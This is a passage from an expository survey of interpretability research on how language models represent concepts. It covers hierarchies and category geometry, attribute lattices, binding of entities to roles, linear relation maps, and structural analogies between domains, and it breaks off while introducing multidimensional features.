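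### One fact, several tasks

Most tests of whether a network uses a representation involve a single task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, bears on how widely the network uses it. The study's method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change to the activation at one layer shifts the final activation, averaged over a thousand texts. Combining this with the unembedding vectors gives one direction for each vocabulary word. Moving the activation along that direction makes the model more disposed to say the word at some point. The study compares these "verbalizable" directions with the rest of the activation.

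Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers although the word never appears. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer to 6. The researchers also built vectors for such unspoken steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing. The verbalizable part of these vectors accounted for only about 10 to 15% of their variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the verbalizable part. Most of what a probe could read about the unspoken step therefore had little effect on the answer.

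The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so they are bound to have some influence on the output. The change from 8 to 6 is stronger evidence, because the model had to compute the new answer from the new animal. Other evidence suggests that many processes read the same direction. One swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The perceptron layers also amplified verbalizable directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

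Yet a model can use a readable fact for one task and not for another. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all three tasks. The use premise must therefore specify a task, just as a claim about a truth direction must specify a layer.

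The result of a failed intervention also applies only to the representation and task tested. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not change where it broke them. The model must have tracked the width in a different form from the one the researchers edited.

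## Kinds and hierarchies as geometry

A network could have directions for "owl", "bird" and "animal", and use all three, without recording that every owl is a bird and every bird is an animal. Relations like these make up a taxonomy, which is probably the part of an ontology that people find easiest to write down. Researchers usually compare networks with WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, with "mammal" below "animal".

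Early results on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, were mixed. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews two of them. In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to tell from two words' vectors whether one names a kind of the other, and concluded that BERT does not represent this relation consistently. In 2021, Limisiewicz and Mareček predicted each word's depth in WordNet and the number of steps between words, using only about twenty dimensions. In a tree, those two quantities determine whether one word names a kind of the other, because "animal" lies above "owl" exactly when the distance between them equals the difference in their depths.

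The relation also has a direction, since all owls are birds but not all birds are owls. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested this by swapping the related words in sentences such as "The word animal relates to dog". The models captured the relation from a specific word to a more general one better than the reverse.

### Why a kind needs a length

Word pairs can define male → female but not "animal", because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives "is an animal" its own vector. Adding this vector to the activation after the last layer must make animal words more likely. It must not make "sparrow" more likely relative to "trout", because it would then mix "animal" with "bird".

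These requirements fix the vector's dot products with the words. Let g(y) be the unembedding vector of the word y after whitening. Adding a vector a to the activation changes the log-odds of y over y′ by a·(g(y) − g(y′)). So a must have the same dot product with every animal word, and a smaller one, also always the same, with every other word. A shift of the origin turns the smaller one into zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of a so that

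a·g(y) = ‖a‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise.

An example vocabulary has three words: sparrow = (2, 0, 0), trout = (0, 2, 0) and table = (0, 0, 2). The following vectors meet the condition.

| Kind | Dot product with sparrow | With trout | With table | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| bird (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| fish (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

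Because these vectors have lengths as well as directions, one can be subtracted from another. The step from animal to bird is (2, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 0), and its dot product with the animal vector is 1 − 1 = 0. The two are orthogonal because the step makes birds more likely relative to other animals, and adding the animal vector must not change that relative likelihood. Park and colleagues prove that the step from any parent to its child is orthogonal to the parent, and that successive steps, such as organism to animal and animal to bird, are orthogonal to each other. Vectors therefore get longer as kinds get narrower. By Pythagoras, the squared length of "bird" is that of "animal" plus that of the step, or 2 + 2 = 4.

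A set of alternatives, such as {bird, fish}, is represented by the shape whose corners are their vectors. In this example, it is the line segment from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0), and the animal vector meets it at a right angle at its midpoint. Adding mammal would make it a triangle, and then adding reptile would make it a tetrahedron. Such shapes are called polytopes. If bird, fish and mammal lay on a single line, no movement along it could make mammals more likely without also changing the odds of birds over fish. A model that can give the three kinds any combination of probabilities therefore needs their vectors to form a triangle.

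### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and vectors with 2,048 entries. They used the 593 noun and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each synset, they used 70% of the words to estimate a vector whose direction gives those words similar scores and separates them from the rest of the vocabulary. They then scored the other 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words. The held-out nouns averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "France", the held-out words also scored close to 0.

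They also calculated the effect of steering. Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the theory requires no change for any pair of a reptile word and a mammal word, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair still changed by a factor of two or three. The vectors had also been estimated from the same words used in this test.

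The cosine between a parent's vector and the vector from parent to child was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as predicted. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same. The orthogonality in Gemma disappeared with the ordinary dot product, without whitening.

### Bleggs and rubes

The three-word vocabulary also shows why this might mean little. The meaningless kind "sparrow or table" has the vector (1, 0, 1), the step from there to "bird" is (1, 0, −1), and their dot product is 0. This kind passes the test because the three word vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, which is roughly the arrangement whitening is meant to produce.

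*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this argument with six letters, grouping a, b and c as "bleggs" and d, e and f as "rubes". If the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal, and then every consistent system of groups has the predicted geometry. The example adds the vectors for a, b and c to get the one for "blegg", but the parent-child result holds exactly only if we average them. Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately there.

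Golechha and colleagues also ran Park and colleagues' code on lists of emotion words and on five lists of unrelated objects, and got much the same pictures as for animals. Polytopes are even easier to obtain than right angles, because any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and three random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on one line.

One of the critics' examples was weaker. They expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions, but their plot seemed to show a right angle. Replying to an earlier version, titled *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one of Park's team pointed out that the plot didn't use an estimate of the joy vector. Estimated from the same word lists, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.22. Park's team also argued that opposites needn't point in opposite directions because some contexts make both words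 more likely, which seems right for a sentence that begins "She was overcome with". The critics still worried about steering, because subtracting joy would not produce sadness.

Park and colleagues added two controls in response. In one, they replaced each parent with a random synset, and the cosine moved far from 0. They took this as a sign that high dimensions alone don't explain the result. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If a random parent r is orthogonal to the child c, then (c − r)·r = −‖r‖², which gives a cosine of about −0.71 when the two have the same length. Random parents should therefore fail simply because the space is high-dimensional.

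The control with shuffled vectors is more informative. It also gave right angles at first, because a parent's words always include its child's words, just as "sparrow or table" includes "sparrow". Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each synset. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vocabulary but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled one.

This is good evidence, but mostly for the earlier finding that words not used to estimate a kind's vector extend as far along it as the words that were used. That is a simpler claim than a geometry of hierarchy. With separate samples, about 30% of the words used to estimate the bird vector weren't used to estimate the animal vector. In the shuffled vocabulary, those words score about 0 on "animal", so the birds average only 0.7 and the step from animal to bird points slightly backwards along the animal vector. In the real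 vocabulary, they score about 1, so the step is orthogonal to the animal vector.

| Result | What happens with shuffled or meaningless groups | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| New members of a kind extend along its vector | They score near 0 | Yes |
| Siblings, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors | Their vectors are nearly orthogonal | Yes |
| The step from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent | The same, unless parent and child come from separate samples of words | Partly |
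| Alternatives form polytopes | The same | No |

The similarity of siblings is a fact about the model's vocabulary, not a consequence of the theorems. In the toy vocabulary, "bird" and "fish" are at right angles even though both contain the animal vector, because their steps away from it point in opposite directions. The finding is fairly weak, since it may only mean that words with related meanings have similar vectors.

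Later work has found broadly the same pattern of right angles. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reran the test on Gemma and found that the steps were close to orthogonal, but not exactly. The same was true in vectors derived only from a model of how often words appear together. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) covers other layers too and reports an average cosine of 0.72 between parent and child, about 0 between the parent and the step to the child, and −0.30 between the steps to two siblings. The negative value may be partly arithmetic. If a parent's vector is close to the average of its children's, the steps to the children sum to nearly zero, so on average they must point away from each other.

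This evidence supports the claim that networks represent kinds at many levels of generality. It gives weaker support to the claim that they represent the relation between levels, because the researchers built that relation into their word lists by putting every bird word on the list for "animal".

### From Osaka to Japan

A better test of the relation is whether one rule can map many different children to their parents, including parents that weren't used to fit the rule. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for such rules in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Unlike Park and colleagues, they could use names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

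For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's computation from the child's activation s to the parent's activation o at a later layer with a linear map,

o ≈ Ws + b,

where W describes how small changes in s affect o, averaged over many examples. They fitted a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each domain. Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a vector that should have a large dot product with the activations for Japanese cities. The maps for places came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test used Asia and Africa.

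Accuracy is the share of children whose true parent has the largest dot product. To test whether the model uses the parent vectors, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the old parent's vector from the child's activation, added a new parent's vector, and counted how often the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline is a standard linear classifier, which had an advantage because its training data included some of the test examples.

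| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, classifier | Successful interventions, linear map | Successful interventions, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Interventions worked least well on the largest model, Qwen3 14B. On examples that all four models shared, they changed its answer as intended for only 12% of organisms, although its map had an accuracy of 0.80. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the model may not encode the information behind its predictions linearly.

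The maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. A map from one domain often identified parents in another, but interventions using it mostly failed there, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. This counts against a single "is a" mechanism for every subject. Sakata and colleagues do find that the vectors form similar shapes in different domains, with an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns. However, only the hierarchy vectors had gone through the fitted maps, which could account for some of the difference.

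The maps' predictions for a single item weren't always consistent across levels. The maps correctly placed Cairo in Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa, but they placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and Eastern Asia, and classed the dolphin as a cetacean and a fish. The researchers had kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the mistakes probably come from the maps and not the model. But since each level has its own map, the method doesn't check whether the model's classifications fit together.

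The word "hierarchy" also covers several relations here. Tokyo is a part of Japan, not a kind of Japan, and Babe Ruth is an individual member of the kind "baseball player". An ontology has to distinguish parts, kinds and members. Some of the difference between domains may reflect these relations.

### Concepts as sets of attributes

Trees also fit many kinds poorly. A sparrow is both a bird and a flying animal, and neither category includes the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models represent a more flexible order. This order comes from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory of classification that starts from a table of objects and attributes.

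| | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | yes | yes | yes |
| penguin | yes | yes | no |
| trout | yes | no | no |
| bat | no | no | yes |

A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object has all those attributes. Sparrow and penguin form a concept with "lays eggs" and "has feathers". Sparrow and bat form another with "flies". Sparrow and trout don't form one, because they share only "lays eggs", which is also true of the penguin. One concept falls under another if its objects are a subset of the other's, or equivalently, if it has all the other's attributes. Any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept that falls under both, and a join, the most specific concept that both fall under. The meet of the feathered egg-layers and the fliers is the concept containing only the sparrow. An order in which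 every two elements have a meet and a join is called a lattice.

Geometrically, each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which divide the space in two. A concept is the region on the "yes" side of all its attributes. Xiong proves that such thresholds always produce a lattice. But every table of yes-or-no answers produces one, even one filled in at random, so the theorem is no more evidence about language models than the polytopes were. Evidence has to come from checking whether the lattice matches a sensible classification.

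Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet with LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which objects had them, and a linear method then found a direction for each attribute. To predict whether owls are birds, Xiong scores how strongly "owl" has each attribute and averages these scores, giving more weight to attributes that are strong in "bird". Swapping the two words can change the result, as it should, since not every bird is an owl. The table gives F1 scores for LLaMA3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and 100 is perfect.

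| Part of WordNet | Attributes | "Is a" relations | "Is a", from average vectors | "Is a", random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Food | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

The other two models had similar scores for attributes, but Mistral's score for "is a" relations among plants was only 57.1. Larger LLaMA-3 models did better, mainly on events and cognition. These are respectable results for a relation that the method was never given directly, but they include many errors for what is supposed to be the model's own order of concepts. The attributes also came from GPT-4o, so the scores show that the models' vectors can support this classification, but not that the models themselves classify things this way.

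The meets are less convincing than the joins. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave words such as "predator", "animal" and "canine", which cover both. Their meet should be something that is both a dog and a wolf, but the method returned "dog", "hound" and "puppy". The meet of "eagle" and "falcon" included "hawk" and "osprey", which are neither. These results look more like lists of similar words, though Xiong counts them as refinements.

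### Classes that nobody supplied

WordNet and GPT-4o both supply the classes in advance, so tests based on them can't reveal a classification that people wouldn't think of. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to let the classes emerge from BERT and from ELMo, a slightly older language model. They trained a probe to answer only one yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity at all. The probe had to answer by way of 32 unlabelled classes:

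P(yes) = σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ·x)),

where x is the vector for the phrase, each wᵢ is the weight vector of one class, and σ turns the total into a probability. The phrase belongs to the class with the highest wᵢ·x. Training rewarded the probe for using many classes overall and for choosing one clearly each time, but never told it that people and dates are different things. Michael and colleagues then compared the classes with human labels, using an F1 score between 0 and 1.

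| Human category | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A human category that emerges in this way is stronger evidence than a successful ordinary probe, which gets the category from its labels. The overall score was 0.50 for both networks, compared with 0.26 for BERT's word vectors before any context and 0.87 for a probe trained on the human labels with BERT. Much of what an ordinary probe can read therefore does not appear in the groups found without those labels.

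The failures are harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues suggest that telling laws and languages apart takes more knowledge of the world. But their training also favoured classes of similar size, which puts rare categories at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that the method can miss existing structure. BERT's tendency to group people with countries and nationalities might come from how it splits rare names into pieces.

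Some of the networks' classes cut across the human ones. The human labels separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but BERT and ELMo both grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers apart. They also divided sentence roles, such as who did something and who was affected, more finely than the human labels. Phrases were spread over the equivalent of about 19 equally common roles in BERT and 22 in ELMo, compared with 9 in the human scheme.

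## How objects, properties and relations are tied together

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe the same two individuals and the same kind of event. If a network stored each sentence as the sum of its vectors for dog, man and biting, the two activations would be identical, because addition ignores order. Zhang and McCoy (2026) raise the same problem for digits in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. A network that reverses 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2 can't work from the sum of the three digits' vectors, because both orders have the same sum.

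The sum lacks binding, a record of which role or property belongs to which object. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this a central objection to neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the dog bit the man can also think that the man bit the dog. They said a theory of the mind should explain why anyone with one of these abilities also has the other.

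The simplest fix is to have a separate vector for each combination, such as "dog as biter" and "man as bitten". "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then have different sums. But the list of features becomes enormous, and nothing connects "dog as biter" with "dog as bitten". A network could learn one without the other, which Fodor and Pylyshyn said doesn't happen in people.

### Fillers and roles

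Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from around 1990, builds combinations from reusable parts called fillers and roles. A filler is a thing, such as the dog, and a role is its place in the relation, such as the biter. Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how the method works.

1. Give each filler and each role a vector. Let dog = (1, 2) and man = (3, 1), and let biter = (1, 0) and bitten = (1, 1).
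2. Bind each filler to its role with the outer product, a table of every entry of the filler times every entry of the role. Dog as biter is the table with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Man as bitten has rows (3, 3) and (1, 1).
3. Add the tables. "The dog bit the man" has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). "The man bit the dog" has rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the two sentences now differ.
4. To find out who did the biting, use an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with the biter role and 0 with the other role. Here it is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of the first table are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the dog. For the second table they are 3 and 1, the man.

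The role vectors are the representation vectors from the earlier cat and happy example, and the unbinding vectors are the corresponding probes. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Each table can be written as a list of four numbers, which is an ordinary vector, so the sentence is still a sum of vectors. Tensor products are therefore compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, but they add the constraint that "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" must share a factor. If they do, we should be able to predict the vector for an unseen combination from its parts.

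### From digits to sentences

Zhang and McCoy tested this by imitating networks' activations. Their encoder receives a list of filler-role pairs, learns a vector for each filler and each role, builds the table, and turns it into an imitation activation with a linear map and an offset. They first applied it to small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. These networks were trained to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the real activation with the imitation, the rest of the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time.

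They then trained the encoder without six combinations, such as token 7 in second place. On sequences containing at least one of these, the networks' accuracy averaged 94% and ranged from 82 to 100% depending on the network and task. This is their most persuasive result, because a scheme with an unrelated vector for every combination would have no vector for a new one.

For language, they used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The imitations had an R² above 0.90 for three embedding models. For three language models, the imitations were of the activation at the full stop, and their R² was above 0.60. Those scores alone aren't evidence of roles, because the sentences differ in only three words and a plain sum of word vectors might also account for much of the variation between them.

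The probes are better evidence. Unbinding is a linear operation, so Zhang and McCoy could calculate a probe for the subject of a sentence instead of fitting one. They undid the encoder's linear map, applied the subject's unbinding vector, and compared the result with the known fillers. Across three models, probes calculated this way identified subjects and objects in about 90 to 100% of new sentences. A sum of word vectors is the same in either order, so a probe applied to it could identify which of the two occupations came first only by chance.

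Word-vector analogies also follow from the scheme. Changing the second digit from 1 to 5 replaces one filler in one role. Subtracting the old vector from the new one cancels everything else, so the offset is the same in every sequence. In the digit networks, analogies between whole sequences gave the right sequence 99.2% of the time, even when the input sequences were allowed as answers. Linzen had found that allowing the input words as answers sharply lowered accuracy on word analogies.

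In one network that reversed sequences perfectly, and so was obviously using the first digit, an ordinary trained probe could read that digit only 59% of the time, and the calculated probe only 57%. The table had 4,096 entries and the activation only 256, so probably no linear map could fully recover the table from the activation.

Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves, and the subject is always the second word in their template, so the role the encoder found could be the grammatical subject, the one who acts, or the second position in the sentence. Passive sentences would help to separate these possibilities. The template also doesn't produce sentences with one clause inside another, such as "the man the dog bit called a nurse", where the man has a role in two events. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was largely about structures like that.

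### Labels for Alice and Bob

A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so it doesn't have to fit a whole sentence into one activation. This creates a different binding problem, because the model has to connect information stored at different tokens. For example, if a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asks for Bob's city, the model has to connect the vector at "Bob" with the vector at "Thailand".

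According to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), models link a person to a country by adding matching labels to their activations. The activation at the person's name is the vector for that person plus a label vector, and the activation at the country is the vector for that country plus a matching label vector. When asked which country goes with the person, the model selects the one whose label matches the person's.

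They extracted the labels by averaging the activations of the first and second countries over many prompts. The countries themselves average out, so subtracting the first average from the second leaves only the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their labels. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that matched the original text.

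| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The two countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The two names' | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the changed answers. The last row is the most convincing evidence that the names and countries carry matching labels. Either swap alone reverses the answers and the two together restore them, which is hard to explain otherwise.

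The labels also transfer between tasks. In a task matching three people to three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's labels with others. Accuracy was 0.88 with labels from the same task and 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes, but only 0.47 with labels from a task with longer attributes (chance is 0.33). In one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

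This bears on Quine's test, because directions looked like predicates without an x to apply to. A label that means neither Alice nor France, but marks both as belonging together, works quite like the x in "x is Alice and x lives in France". However, the label lasts for only one text, and in the next text the same label might go to a square and its colour. So this is good evidence that models keep track of individuals within a text, but it doesn't establish that they have a lasting stock of them.

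Labels also work less well in long lists. With two pairs, a label meaning "first" or "second" is enough. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups. In a short version of the test, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains.

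| Content of the copied activation | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The place in the list of the person asked about (second) | jam |
| The name of the person asked about (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

In long lists, position determined the model's answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of one Gemma model's answers, and many of its other answers were items from neighbouring groups. The name and the pointer mattered more there. The pointer isn't just the answer itself, because when the second prompt's answer was a food missing from the first prompt, the copied activation didn't make the model output that food.

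A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only place scored 0.44, lower than one that treated every item in the list as equally likely. A model can therefore distinguish two individuals clearly and still partly confuse the ninth with the tenth, unlike variables in logic, which stay fully distinct.

### Relations as maps

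The model could read Alice's home country in the prompt, but it has to recall from its weights that Miles Davis played the trumpet. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether each relation between a subject and an object corresponds to one linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, like Sakata and colleagues' maps from cities to countries. Here s is the activation at the subject's last token and o is the final activation, from which the model produces the object. They estimated each map from eight examples, scaled up W because it underestimated how much o changes with s, and compared the map's answers with the model's own.

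"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested linear maps for 47 relations, mainly on the language model GPT-J, using only facts that the model knew. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for a majority of subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method reproduced more than 6% of the model's answers. The model could name the chief executives of 69 companies, so it must find those names in some other way.

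Adding a fixed offset to the subject, as in the step from "man" to "woman", did worse than using a matrix. This would be expected if the activation for Miles Davis contains "trumpet" in one subspace and his birthplace in another. The relation "plays" then has to select the first subspace, and "was born in" the second. A matrix can do this, but adding the same vector to every musician can't. On this view, a relation is a kind of unbinding, where the instrument is the role and the trumpet is its filler. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) develops a theory of this type, in which the answer for each relation can be read linearly from part of the subject's vector.

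The maps also help to predict how changing an activation will change the model's answer. For example, running the map for "plays" backwards gives the change to Miles Davis's activation that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". Such edits tended to work more often for relations whose maps matched the model's answers more often. The correlation across relations was 0.84 when the researchers chose the settings that made the edits work best.

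Still, it isn't clear that the maps capture relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that a map agreed with the language model OLMo-3-7B on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then calculated which words the model was likely to produce about each subject after the neutral phrase "is known for". This calculation used no information about the relation, yet it predicted which relations had good maps, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.74 across 28 relations. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The results for capitals and fathers fit this pattern, since France is strongly associated with Paris but few people are known for their fathers.

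Rohweder and colleagues also tested the parts of the maps separately, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its matrix term, Ws, with the one from the map for largest cities and kept its own constant, b. With b alone, it gave none. The matrix seems to supply what the model associates with the country, and the constant seems to shift the output towards capitals.

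In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation and reached a compatible conclusion. They found that the maps extracted broad properties that several relations share. For example, the map from capital cities to their countries and the map from foods to their countries both extracted "country of X". Someone writing an ontology would separate these relations, because being the capital of Italy is different from being a dish from Italy.

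The scoring also inflates the results for some relations, because it counts only the first token of each answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's predicted university began with "University", so a map that always gave that token would score fairly well without encoding where anyone studied. A low score, on the other hand, may be due to how the map was estimated. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* fitted linear maps with more data per relation and could read answers from subjects where Hernandez and colleagues had reported a lack of linear encoding. The 48% therefore applies to one way of estimating maps in one model, and I would not read it as the share of a network's relations that are linear.

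### A pattern without a direction

A relation could also exist in a network without a vector or map of its own. For example, a four-dimensional space might contain three moves, from cold water to warm, warm to boiling, and cold to boiling, that each match a move between temperatures.

| Move between water words | Vector | Move between temperatures | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold → warm | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 8 → 35 °C | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
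| warm → boiling | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 35 → 100 °C | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| cold → boiling | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 8 → 100 °C | (0, 0, 2, 1) |

Every water move is at right angles to every temperature move, so the two domains share no direction for "warmer". But the cosines between the three moves in one domain match those in the other (0.71, 0.89 and 0.95), so the two sets have the same shape. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this a second-order isomorphism in 1970. They argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be more like that of a rectangle than that of a green flash.

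In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in Gemma-2-2B. They made a vector for each of 18 water words, such as "ice", "slush" and "boiling water", by averaging activations over texts that featured it and subtracting the average for texts that didn't. They did the same for temperatures from −20 to 110 °C. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts none of the water words. They then compared 49 moves between water words with the matching moves between temperatures.

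The two patterns of similarity had a rank correlation of 0.62. When the researchers shuffled which word went with which temperature, the average correlation was 0.31, and 95% of shuffles gave a correlation below about 0.41. The shuffled average is above zero because two moves that share an endpoint tend to be similar whatever the labels. Matching moves had an average cosine of only 0.07. Even within a domain the moves were weakly aligned, so there was no single "warmer" direction for water either.

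Two models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The method also found shared patterns between war and argument (attack and criticise, surrender and concede) and between size and importance, although the texts used every word literally. The evidence for a shared pattern between food and ideas was less stable, and only 2 of 10 pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, passed the test.

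The temperature result may have a more ordinary explanation. Water words and numbers both form ordered scales, and any two scales that bend in a similar way might match when paired in order. Shuffling destroys the order, so it can't rule this out. Pairing the water words with ages or prices would help test this explanation. The result for war and argument is harder to explain this way because they don't form a scale. Many of the temperature vectors were also poor at making the model mention the temperature they stood for.

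If the pattern is real, the relation between boiling water and 100 °C depends on where their two vectors lie among their neighbours, and neither vector contains it alone. Similarly, a street map has no symbol for "north of", but anyone can see that one street is north of another by comparing their positions. Even a complete list of directions in activation space would miss such a relation. When Cowley and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder on the texts, "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 most active latents.

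A later layer can read a direction with a single dot product, but reading an arrangement takes more steps. The network would have to map one domain onto the other (in the toy example, by moving the first two entries into the last two places) and then compare positions. Attention could do this, since it can transform two vectors differently before taking their dot product, and Cowley and colleagues cite one known case in which it does. They haven't shown that Gemma does it for temperature. One could test this by moving the vector for "boiling water" to the place of "cool water" within its own domain and checking whether the model then gives a lower number when asked how hot the water is.

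## Features that are not single directions

If a language model stored the days of the week along one direction, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. Arranging the days in a circle keeps the two adjacent but takes two dimensions. Any two different directions also span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that the network has a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell whether a plane holds one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional ones.

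### When a plane holds one feature

They let a feature be a list of numbers instead of a single strength. Such a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

1. Separability: a and b are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example.
2. Mixture: for one group of inputs b is constant, and the remaining inputs form a separate group. Dog breeds would be like this if each breed had its own direction and no text activated two of them.

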